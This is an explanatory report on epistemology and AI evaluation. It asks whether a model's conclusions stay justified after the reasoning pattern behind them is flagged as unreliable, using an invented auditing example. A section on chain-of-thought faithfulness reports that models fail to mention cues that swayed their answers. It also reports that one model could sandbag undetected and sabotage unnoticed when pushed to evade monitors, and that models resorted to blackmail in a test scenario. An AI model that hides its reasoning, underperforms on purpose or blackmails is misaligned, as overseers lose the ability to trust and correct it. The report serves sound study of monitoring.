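# Whether an AI model's output is still justified once the reasoning behind it is flagged as unreliable

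## The question and the principle behind it

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, philosophers debate what someone should do with a belief after getting reason to doubt the reasoning that produced it. People who build and test AI models face a version of this question. A developer may discover that a model often goes wrong when it reasons in a certain way, and by then the model may have reached many conclusions that way, a lot of them true. Someone has to decide whether to keep believing them.

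Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes an auditing agent that concludes a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, though, and nothing else in the records supports the conclusion. The rest of this example, including the figures, is invented. The developer randomly picks 200 of the agent's other conclusions of this kind, checks each against the bank's records, and finds 110 right and 90 wrong. The developer therefore flags this way of reasoning as unreliable, but nobody has checked the conclusion about this invoice.

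The step from "same identifier" to "paid twice" is an inference pattern, a repeatable way of getting from given information to a conclusion (philosophers often call this an "inference rule"). The developer's result is a flag, meaning a finding by a developer, evaluator or automated checker that an inference pattern, or one use of it, is unreliable.

*Descent principle: if one has good reason to distrust an inference pattern, a belief resting only on that pattern is unjustified.*

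The principle applies even if the belief is true, and even if this particular inference was sound. In the example, it doesn't affect the 110 conclusions that the developer confirmed, because the bank's records now support them. Under the principle, the unchecked conclusions are no longer justified, even though somewhat more than half of them are true if the sample is representative.

Philosophers discuss the idea under the names "higher-order defeat" and "level-bridging." "Descent principle" is just this report's label for the step from a doubt about reasoning to a verdict on its product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes level-bridging principles as specifying how beliefs about the world should fit with beliefs about one's own rationality or reliability. Many of these principles prescribe how confident to be. The descent principle is cruder because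 it only classifies a belief as justified or unjustified.

### Good reason to distrust

The descent principle applies only when there is a positive reason to distrust the pattern. Lacking a reason to trust it is much more common, since nobody has audited most of the inferences that people or models make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the epistemologists Vavova and Christensen draw the same distinction for a related requirement called Independence, under which people must judge a challenge to their reasoning without relying on the challenged reasoning. In one version, people must revise a belief to the extent that they lack a good independent reason to trust it. In the other, which is closer to the descent principle, they must revise it to the extent that they have good independent reason to think themselves mistaken. Vavova and Christensen argue that the first version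 leads to scepticism and the second avoids it.

Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, gives a more basic reason for the restriction. He criticizes philosophers who confuse being justified in believing something with being justified in believing that one is justified. In his view, someone who correctly assumes that the local newspaper is reliable, without ever having thought about it, can still learn the local news from it. Similarly, he says that although cardboard would not nourish anyone, a meal may still be nourishing when the diner cannot rule out that it is cardboard.

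So a developer's failure to audit the shared-identifier pattern doesn't make the model's conclusions any less justified. Alston's argument doesn't extend to a developer who has audited the pattern and found 90 errors, because he writes about missing assurances, not evidence of failure. But it does show that the descent principle needs a defence. The principle moves from a doubt about reasoning to a verdict on a belief one level down, and that step may well be right, but it is a substantive claim that has to be argued for. Alston criticises the philosopher Roderick Chisholm for moving between levels without noticing that the move needed a defence.

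Schoenfield (2022) argues that aiming only at truth or accuracy gives a deliberator no motive to lower confidence in response to some forms of doubt but not others. This challenges the natural view that learning one's faculties are impaired is a good reason to give up a belief, while a mere reminder that one could be wrong is not. Schoenfield takes the argument to support a radical permissivism about higher-order defeat. If that is correct, defenders of the descent principle would have to appeal to something beyond the aim of accuracy to explain what counts as a "good reason" for doubt.

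### Resting only on the pattern

A person can have good grounds for a claim and still not believe it on those grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two claims, q and r, that together entail a third, p. Arthur might believe p out of wishful thinking, or he might reason confusedly from q and r and reach p by luck. In either case his belief in p is not justified, even though he has excellent grounds for it.

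Arthur has what philosophers call propositional justification, meaning good grounds for the claim. But he doesn't believe the claim on those grounds in a proper way, so he lacks doxastic justification.

In the descent principle, "resting only on" refers to the grounds that a belief actually has. Suppose the audit folder also contains a bank statement with two identical payments to the same supplier. If the model used the statement, its conclusion has a second support, and the principle does not apply when the identifier pattern is flagged. If the model never used the statement, its conclusion still rests only on the shared identifier. The developer could properly believe that conclusion after reading the statement, even though the model believed it improperly.

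This makes the principle primarily a claim about doxastic justification. Whether a flag also destroys the grounds themselves is a separate question. Some philosophers answer that a person can have propositional justification for a belief without doxastic justification. *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence and Rationality* defends a similar view about rationality rather than justification. It holds that a person's evidence can support the conjunction "p, but my evidence does not support p", although nobody could rationally believe that conjunction on the basis of that evidence.

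### Unjustified, as opposed to false

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes epistemic justification as the "right standing of a person's beliefs with respect to knowledge". Philosophers disagree about what right standing consists of, but most agree that it differs from truth. Someone who believes that the sky is blue because a horoscope said so has a true belief but no justification for it. Physicists in the late 1700s plausibly had justification for a theory that turned out to be false, since they had Newton's arguments and their colleagues agreed with them.

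A flag therefore doesn't justify concluding the opposite. In the developer's sample, 110 of 200 flagged conclusions were right, so the developer would be wrong to take that result as a sign that the company had *not* paid twice. The principle also allows moderate confidence. Someone who knows only that the conclusion belongs to a class of which 55 per cent are right can reasonably think it about 55 per cent likely. That estimate is based on the developer's sample and is much weaker than an outright belief that the company paid twice.

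Two families of theory disagree about what gives a belief its standing. According to internalists, a belief is justified only if the believer has conscious access to the reasons or evidence that support it. On that view a flag can change a belief's standing, because it puts a new consideration within somebody's reach. (For an AI model it is unclear whose reach matters, the model's or the developer's.)

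Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified only if the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who proposed the theory in 1979, left the required proportion vague, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reliabilism puts it above one half and "presumably, quite a lot greater". A pattern that is right 55 per cent of the time would probably not be reliable enough. So for a reliabilist, the invoice conclusion was unjustified before anyone drew a sample, and the flag only revealed this.

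Reliabilism also helps separate a bad pattern from a bad premise. In Goldman's account of inference, a new belief is justified when the beliefs it was inferred from were themselves justified and the process is conditionally reliable, which roughly means that it tends to produce true conclusions from true premises. Either condition can fail while the other holds. If the ledger's identifiers *were* unique and a clerk had mistyped one of them, the model's pattern would be fine but its premise would be false. The fix would be to correct the entry and rerun the audit. A developer who mistook the typing error for a fault in the pattern would throw out a good way of reasoning. Agolli likewise calls reasoning "sound" when it responds competently to the information it starts from, even if that information is misleading.

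The invoice case is too easy a test of the descent principle, because the model's pattern really is poor. *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* points out that standard theories tend to agree that a conclusion is unjustified when the agent reasoned badly without noticing, so the principle isn't needed here. The principle changes the verdict only when the reasoning was good and the reason to distrust it is misleading.

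### The Hypoxia case and the kinds of defeater

The best-known example of that harder situation is Hypoxia, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells from several earlier versions. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised aeroplane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that the evidence from her gauges, dials and maps supports one of the two answers, yes or no, to a degree of about 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the evidence in fact supports. Then she sees from her altitude that she is at great risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this height get the right answer only half the time.

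Her gauges, dials and maps are first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question she is reasoning about. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether her reasoning was sound. The case is hard because both natural reactions to it are sensible. Setting out over the Pacific would be reckless, so it seems she should lose confidence. But her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, and the gauges still support what they supported before. Defenders of the descent principle add that if she could keep her belief, she could use it to dismiss the warning. Opponents reply that a false alarm about the person reading the evidence does not make good evidence any worse.

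If the altitude does take away her justification, it acts as a defeater, which is information that removes a belief's justification. Epistemologists usually start with two kinds. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, as a letter from the supplier would if it complained of receiving only one payment. An undercutting defeater stops the grounds from supporting the conclusion, without supporting the opposite. In the standard example, someone believes a wall is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The wall's appearance no longer supports the belief, although the wall may still be red.

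Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that hypoxia is not another case of undercutting, although it resembles one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, the difference lies in what the believer can still say about the original judgment. The viewer of the wall can say, "Looking red is generally good evidence of being red, and I responded to it properly until I heard about the light." Aisha cannot say the same about her readings. If she takes the altitude seriously, she has to doubt whether they ever supported her conclusion and whether she weighed them correctly.

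Feldman's contrast also applies to flags on AI models, and the invoice flag could be of either kind. If identifiers were unique until last month, when a software change began to reuse them, then the old pattern was a good one, the model applied it properly, and the news about the software undercuts the conclusion just as the red light does. If identifiers were never unique and the model never had grounds to treat them as unique, the developer's finding casts doubt on whether the entries ever supported the conclusion, which is closer to Aisha's case. Either history could produce the same 110 out of 200, so the developer can't tell from the number alone which kind of defeater is present. The distinction matters because a philosopher can deny that Aisha's altitude defeats anything and still agree that the red light does, and the dispute over the descent principle is mostly about flags like Aisha's.

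*Dispossessing Defeat* offers another proposal about what such a defeater removes. It argues that the standard kinds of defeater do not satisfactorily account for misleading self-doubt, and suggests that in these cases the agent loses possession of some of her original reasons. On this view, Aisha's gauge readings would still support her conclusion, but she would no longer possess them as reasons.

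### Flags on a pattern and flags on one output

The developer's sample concerns every conclusion that the model draws from shared identifiers. A flag can also be much narrower. A reviewer who checks the model's working on this one invoice might find that it compared the wrong two rows of the ledger. Such a located error shows that this use of the pattern went wrong, but by itself gives little reason to doubt any other use. A flag on the pattern itself casts doubt even on conclusions that nobody has examined, without identifying a mistake in any of them.

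Joshua DiPaolo (2018), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, noticed a related feature of higher-order evidence, which is that it typically threatens a belief regardless of what the belief is about. Aisha's altitude would have threatened whatever she was working out at the time, whereas the red light undercuts the belief that the wall is red but not the belief that it isn't.

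Some flags attached to a single output are based on a pattern across many outputs. In another of Agolli's cases, an agent inspects the source code of a software library and soundly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record finds no particular error in the investigation, but warns that investigations with these features usually turn out to be defective. The evidence for the warning comes entirely from other reports of the same type, and in this case it is misleading. The descent principle matters most for this kind of flag, because there is little left to dispute once a reviewer has found an actual error.

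### Two norms that resemble the principle

In Agolli's version of the invoice case, the agent has a self-assessment, a part that judges whether the agent's own conclusions are justified. The self-assessment correctly judges the invoice conclusion to be unsupported, but the agent keeps the conclusion. This is called epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while judging that one is not justified in believing it.

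Two different norms forbid B and J from both being true, where B is "the agent believes p" and J is "the agent judges its belief in p to be unjustified".

- The wide-scope norm bans the combination: never B and J together. An agent can comply by giving up the belief or by giving up the judgment.
- The narrow-scope norm orders a particular revision: whenever J holds, give up B.

A designer can build the narrow-scope norm into a system as a rule that withdraws every conclusion the system's self-assessment rejects. Agolli calls this rule the veto and argues that it does more than enforce the wide-scope ban. A philosopher can accept the ban and still hold that, when a warning is misleading, the right response is to drop the judgment against the belief and keep the belief.

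The descent principle is closer to the narrow-scope norm, since both count against the belief, but they apply under different conditions. The narrow-scope norm applies whenever a model judges its belief unjustified, however poor the grounds for that judgment. A model that was far too doubtful of its own reasoning might judge every conclusion it reached unjustified, and the norm would then require it to give up all of them. The descent principle would not count any of them as unjustified on that account, because a baseless judgment is not a good reason to distrust a conclusion. Conversely, a model might have the developer's figures but form no view about whether its invoice conclusion was justified. It would violate neither norm, but under the descent principle its conclusion would still be unjustified.

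## Finding out what the output rests on

The descent principle covers a conclusion only if the conclusion rests solely on the flagged pattern. So the developer has to find out why the model reached the invoice conclusion before asking whether the flag removes its justification. Reading the model's own explanation is the obvious method, but such explanations often leave out something that influenced the answer.

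### The basing relation

In philosophy, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason someone holds it. Arthur had excellent grounds for p but believed it out of wishful thinking, and nobody could have discovered this by checking only his grounds and his conclusion. An evaluator who finds good support for a model's conclusion in its input has the same problem, because the model may not have used that support.

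According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers most often analyse basing as a kind of causing, but not every way of causing a belief counts. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, is startled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause the belief but isn't a reason for it. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, gives another example. Hunger may send you to the food cupboard, where you come to believe that there are cookies inside, but your hunger has no bearing on whether that belief is justified. In the invoice case, an instruction to look for duplicate payments might have the same role as the hunger. Deleting the instruction could well make the conclusion disappear, but it still wouldn't be one of the model's grounds.

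There are rivals to the causal account. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists three:

- a belief rests on a reason if the reason seems to the believer to be a good one;
- a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason;
- a belief rests on whatever the believer would cite in its defence.

On the last account, an evaluator could more or less find out what the output rests on by asking the model. The causal and dispositional accounts require the evaluator to change something and see what happens. These two accounts suit the descent principle better, because a flag concerns how the model reaches its conclusions, regardless of what it would cite afterwards.

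### Two sufficient grounds

Suppose the model used both the shared identifier and the bank statement with the two identical payments, and either would have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with four corner legs and one centre leg, where either the corner legs or the centre leg could hold it up alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The belief rests on both reasons, so the descent principle does not apply to it.

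The difficult case is one in which someone has a good reason for a belief but doesn't base the belief on it. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent, and he recognises that it does. But the crime is so grisly that he badly wants the culprit to have been found, and without his faith in the cards, that wish would stop him from believing in the client's innocence. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, since the lawyer's belief depended only on the cards.

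Marshall Swain took Lehrer's side and proposed that a belief also rests on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been missing. Joseph Tolliver replied with the case of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. If she had somehow held both beliefs without the measurement, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length, but her actual belief about the length plainly doesn't rest on the period.

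This dispute matters to anyone who tests a model by removing information. If the model still reaches the same conclusion, the tester has learned that something else *would have* supported it. That comes close to what Swain's definition requires, but Goldman would say it isn't enough. For the descent principle, Goldman's position seems right, because an unread bank statement doesn't repair a bad inference from identifiers.

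Kevin McCain's 2012 theory comes closest to a method for testing what a belief is based on. Roughly, a reason causes a belief if changing the reason would change the belief once any redundant causes are removed. To test a table's centre leg, for example, you would remove the corner legs first. McCain also requires that the reasons in the basis together be enough to produce the belief, and that each be an *actual* cause of it. The last condition is hard to test, because removing reasons mainly shows what a reason could do rather than whether it actually caused the belief.

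### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They usually test for faithfulness by planting a cue in the question, checking whether the cue changed the answer, and then looking for any mention of the cue in the text.

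Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted features in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed authority, which shifted the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were, if anything, longer than those that did.

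Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes both experiments and extends the second to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer. The five hints that added text to the question influenced 10,276 answers, and a judging model found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but acknowledged being told that they had previously given the hinted answer only 35.5 per cent of the time.

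These rates are much higher than the 2025 ones, but the difference isn't good evidence of a trend. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments and went from 39 to 74.8 per cent, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second way of scoring the 10,276 answers gave 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. Some answers counted as influenced by a cue might also have changed anyway, since each model saw each version of a question only once. None of these percentages can be assumed to hold for an auditing agent. It does seem well supported that every model sometimes failed to mention a cue that had apparently changed its answer.

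Young's paper also reports a rough keyword count, in which about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A developer who has kept only the agent's final report therefore has the less informative text. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If auditing agents behave similarly, a report in the invoice case that never mentions the bank statement is poor evidence that the model ignored it.

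An explanation can also describe a method that the model didn't use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computation of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A developer who believed this explanation and had reason to think the model was bad at carrying would distrust the answer, even though the model hadn't used carrying to produce it.

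The internal method may also differ between models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating the helices.

Agolli distinguishes three things, which helps explain such gaps: a system may contain information, its process for keeping or dropping conclusions may use that information, and its self-assessment may have access to it. None of these guarantees the next. Agolli cites an experiment by Lindsey (2025), who inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and then asked the models about those states. Even under the most favourable conditions, the most capable models succeeded in only about 20 per cent of trials.

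Reading the chain of thought may also be getting less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September, reports lower "monitorability" than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that someone reading the reasoning is less able to tell what the model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra can better control its own chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, says the drop holds across most output lengths.

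OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. It also found no sign of reasoning encoded in ordinary text, which it takes to mean that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring for an auditing agent, because although the agent probably has no motive to hide anything, the step from "same identifier" to "paid twice" is so short that a model could take it without writing it down.

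A written explanation can still help investigators decide what to test first. If the invoice report cites the shared identifier, for example, it makes sense to test that identifier first.

### Testing what the output depends on

The simplest test is to remove or alter the suspect premise and rerun the model many times, because the same input can produce different answers. If the conclusion disappears, it probably depended on that premise. If it remains, something else in the input can produce it.

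Either result can mislead. If the ledger is missing a column, the model may become cautious about everything and drop the conclusion for reasons that have little to do with the flagged pattern. Changing one identifier so that the two no longer match avoids the gap, but it also gives the model new evidence that the payments were for different invoices. The conclusion may also survive because the identifier still appears in a file name, or because the folder contains a note the model wrote after its first run, listing the invoice as a duplicate. With such a note, the model would recover its conclusion from a consequence of that conclusion, much as Tolliver's student could recover the length from the period.

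A more targeted test keeps the identifiers in the input but blocks the inference from them. The developer might tell the model that identifiers in this ledger repeat, or edit the step that makes the inference out of its chain of thought. If the model still reaches the same conclusion, it can apparently do so without the pattern.

But the model may go on using the pattern without mentioning it, as the models in the hint experiments often did. Telling it about the flag may also give its conclusion a new basis. On Keith Korcz's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a belief stops resting on a reason once the believer judges that the reason is not a good one. Someone might believe that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because all great poets are revolutionaries and he was a revolutionary. They might then notice that the argument is invalid but keep the belief because he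 won the Nobel Prize. The basis of the belief changes even though they never stop holding it. Similarly, a model that is told about the repeating identifiers and then uses the bank statement gives the developer a better-supported conclusion but very little information about the original one.

Editing the chain of thought by hand can also mislead. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail in a scenario where models often resort to it. Sentences that people had written, or that came from another model or context, had effects close to zero, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point, which the researchers selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So if a developer deletes a step by hand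 and the conclusion doesn't change, the reason may be that the model ignored or overrode the edit.

This is the argument for resampling. The evaluator keeps the chain of thought up to a given step, lets the model continue from there many times, and compares the answers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) explains why it isn't enough to cut the reasoning short and force an early answer. If a decisive step always comes late, every step before it will look useless. Resampling has a weak point as well, since the model may just write the same step again in other words. The paper therefore counts only the continuations in which the replacement differs in meaning:

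*importance of a step = D_KL(answers when a different step replaces it ‖ answers when it stays)*

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution of answers departs from another, and is zero if they are the same. If replacing a step cut the share of runs ending in "paid twice" from 96 to 30 per cent, the step's importance would be about 1.65, using natural logarithms. A change from 50 to 54 per cent would give about 0.003.

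Macar and colleagues also exclude continuations in which the removed idea reappears later. They applied this to the blackmail scenario, where the models' reasoning often mentions self-preservation. They took 20 chains of thought from each of four models and resampled 100 times at each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that formed a plan scored higher. A reason stated outright in the text may therefore have had almost no effect on the decision. The researchers call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles what was happening inside the models.

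Resampling can also miss an influence that never appears as a step. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues collected 40 chains of thought in which a model had given a hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait", a common sign that a model is reconsidering, also appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted chains of thought. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". A matching identifier could influence a model in the same way, by making it less inclined to check the alternatives. An evaluator looking for a single decisive step might then find that no step had much effect.

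The remaining option is to look at the model's internal states. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who trained probes, small classifiers that read internal states, to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. So a model's internal states can carry information about what its answer will depend on before there is any reasoning to read.

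A successful probe shows only that the model contains this information, in Agolli's sense. Showing that the model uses it requires changing the internal state and seeing whether the answer changes too. Tracing the computation in detail, as in the addition case, gives the method's developers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Moore (2023) argues that beliefs rest on other mental states and never on brain processing. If something similar holds for models, even a map of the internal computation would describe how the conclusion came about without yet identifying its grounds. This may not matter much for the descent principle, as long as the evaluator can recognise the computation as a use of the flagged pattern.

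### The invoice conclusion with the identifiers hidden

Suppose the developer hides the identifiers, reruns the audit 100 times, and gets "paid twice" in 30 runs. The 30 per cent is how often the audit reaches that conclusion without the identifiers, not the share of the original conclusion's support that came from elsewhere.

The developer needs to compare runs with the identifiers hidden, where the model concluded "paid twice" 30 times in 100, with runs where they are visible. If the model also reaches that conclusion in 30 of 100 visible runs, hiding the identifiers made no measurable difference, and the flag may concern a pattern that had little to do with the conclusion. If the figure is 96 instead, the developer can estimate how many of those conclusions depended on the identifiers by imagining each visible run paired with a hidden run that uses the same random draws. At most 30 of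 the 96 conclusions could survive in the hidden runs, and at least 26 must, because only 4 of the 30 could be paired with visible runs that didn't conclude "paid twice". So between 66 and 70 of the 96 conclusions, or roughly seven in ten, depended on the identifiers. Even this is a little too precise, since 30 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22 to 40 per cent.

The remaining 26 to 30 conclusions, which would have survived, might rest partly on the bank statement, or the model might be guessing. The developer can follow McCain's advice to set the other causes aside by hiding the statement as well.

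| Identifiers | Bank statement | "Paid twice" in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 96 |
| visible | hidden | 95 |
| hidden | visible | 30 |
| hidden | hidden | 2 |

When both are hidden, the model almost never reaches the conclusion, so it isn't guessing, and the statement accounts for nearly all of the 30. But the identifiers are almost always enough without the statement. These figures would fit a model that weighs both documents every time, but they would fit equally well a model that stops looking once it sees matching identifiers and uses the statement only when it has nothing else to go on. For the second model, the statement is like the lawyer's unused argument, and the descent principle applies to every conclusion it drew from matching identifiers, including those it would still have reached without them.

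More reruns of the same kind won't distinguish these two models, which differ in what happens while the identifiers are visible. The record of the original run might distinguish them if the agent has to open files to read them and the system logs each one it opens. Such a log is better evidence than the agent's explanation because it doesn't rely on the agent to report what it did. If the agent opened the statement before reaching its conclusion, the statement may or may not have played a part, and the developer would have to resample from that point to find out. If the agent never opened the statement, the original conclusion did not rest on it, no matter how often reruns without the identifiers reach the same conclusion.

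## Judging how strong a reason the flag gives

Suppose the log shows that the agent never opened the bank statement, so its conclusion rested only on the shared identifier. The descent principle then applies if the developer's flag is a good reason to distrust the pattern. A record of 110 right and 90 wrong seems like a good reason, but how strong it is depends on how the developer chose those 200 conclusions and described the pattern. If the flag came from an automated checker, its strength would also depend on how often the checker makes mistakes and how common faulty reasoning was to begin with.

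### What the sample supports

With 110 of 200 right, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the pattern's true success rate is

*0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 48 to 62 per cent.*

Even 62 per cent is a poor record for an audit, so the developer has good reason to distrust the pattern. If the developer had checked only 20 conclusions and found 11 right, the interval would run from about a third to about three quarters, and the flag would be a much weaker reason for distrust.

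The interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. Suppose the agent had reached 10,000 conclusions of this kind, and the developer had checked only the 200 that suppliers complained about. The 90 errors found might be the only ones, in which case the pattern would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

An old sample can mislead too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frise's argument that a process may be more reliable at one time than at another, as weather forecasting is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. If the bookkeeping software started reusing identifiers last month, a sample from the whole year would make the pattern look more reliable than it now is.

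A pattern of reasoning can be too unreliable to justify a belief and still provide evidence for it. Suppose that the agent compares pairs of ledger entries and concludes "paid twice" whenever the identifiers match. If 5 per cent of all the pairs are real duplicates, but 55 per cent of the matching pairs are, then a match makes a duplicate much more likely, even though the agent's conclusion is wrong 45 per cent of the time.

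*(110 / 90) ÷ (5 / 95) ≈ 23*

So a match multiplies the odds of a duplicate by about 23, or between 18 and 31 allowing for sampling error, and raises the chance of one from 5 to 55 per cent. (Some philosophers hold that confidence should equal the expected reliability of one's reasoning, which would also be 55 per cent here.) An auditor with thousands of pairs to check would therefore be sensible to start with the matching ones.

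### Which pattern the inference belongs to

The developer described the pattern as inferring a double payment from matching identifiers. The same inference fits many other descriptions, each with its own success rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these descriptions the generality problem.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the standard example. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a repeatable type of process can have a success rate, and hers belongs to an unlimited number of types. She is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. She is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window), which is generally unreliable.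 A theory that ties justification to reliability cannot determine whether her belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts.

Very narrow types make the problem worse. According to PhilArchive's summary of the topic, a belief can count as moderately, highly or impeccably justified depending on the type, and the impeccable rating may come from a type whose only member is a true belief.

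The invoice case has the same problem. Suppose the invoice is for a monthly subscription and the two payments are equal. The developer's records might then contain four success rates (again, the figures are invented).

| Description of the pattern | Right | Checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| any conclusion the agent draws | 1,840 | 2,000 | 92% |
| matching identifiers | 110 | 200 | 55% |
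| matching identifiers, equal amounts | 72 | 80 | 90% |
| matching identifiers, equal amounts, monthly subscription | 3 | 10 | 30% |

All four descriptions are true of the inference, but if the developer wanted 85 per cent reliability, the pattern would pass under only two of them.

Conee and Feldman ask for a general rule that picks out the relevant type. They reject choosing a type case by case to fit a favoured verdict, and they reject types such as "belief based on adequate evidence", which assume what reliability was supposed to explain. They argue that everyday descriptions also fail, because a hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Jönsson, who showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that viewers largely agreed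 on how to describe the process. Two developers might similarly agree that the agent "matched the identifiers", but that description could be too broad.

A more promising approach uses psychology to choose the type. In Jack Lyons's version, the type is the procedures that caused the belief, plus any conditions, such as lighting, that affect how they run. The colour of Smith's socks is irrelevant because it didn't affect what she saw. For the invoice, the developer would have to find out whether the agent compares amounts at all, perhaps by changing the amounts and rerunning the audit. If it doesn't, the last two rows of the table describe kinds of invoice rather than ways of reasoning, and the relevant figure is 55 per cent.

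This approach suits the descent principle but doesn't solve the whole problem. Conee and Feldman doubt that psychology will always pick out a single type, and Lyons's types are often so narrow that a developer would have few cases to count. Three correct results out of ten, for instance, are compatible with a true rate from about 11 to 60 per cent.

The developer may also want to know how likely it is that the company paid this invoice twice. The amounts matter here even if the agent ignored them, because the developer can still use them as evidence. If the payments were equal and the invoice was not for a subscription, the developer could be very confident that the company had paid twice (the table implies that this conclusion is right in 69 out of 70 such cases), even though the agent used a poor method to reach it.

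James Beebe proposed using such details to define the type itself. His rule is to start with everything produced by the same procedure and narrow it to the broadest class that contains the case and that no further statistically relevant detail would divide. "Matching identifiers" is too broad under this rule, because the pattern is right 90 per cent of the time when the amounts are equal and only 32 per cent when they differ. Dutant and Olsson object that the rule either fails to pick out a unique type or makes reliability the same thing as truth.

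Bishop, in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* (2010), argues that the problem matters even to people who aren't reliabilists. He claims that it arises whenever people justify a belief by appealing to the reliability of the reasoning behind it, and that every plausible theory has to allow for such appeals. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that Bishop's examples pose no such problem for some theories. Juan Comesaña argued that every theory needs an account of what a belief rests on, and that reliabilists can use that account to find the relevant type of reasoning. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that Comesaña's solution fails and that theories based on evidence have no parallel difficulty.

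A developer who flags a pattern because of its track record has to choose which cases count towards that record. Tests of what a conclusion rests on may show that the agent relied on the identifiers, but they do not settle whether the pattern is matching identifiers in this ledger or in every ledger. A sensible precaution is to settle how to describe the pattern before looking at the errors. A developer who tries 20 irrelevant ways of dividing the sample, each with a 5 per cent chance of a spurious result, has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one group in which the agent seems unusually bad or good (if the 20 tests are independent).

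### A flag on one output

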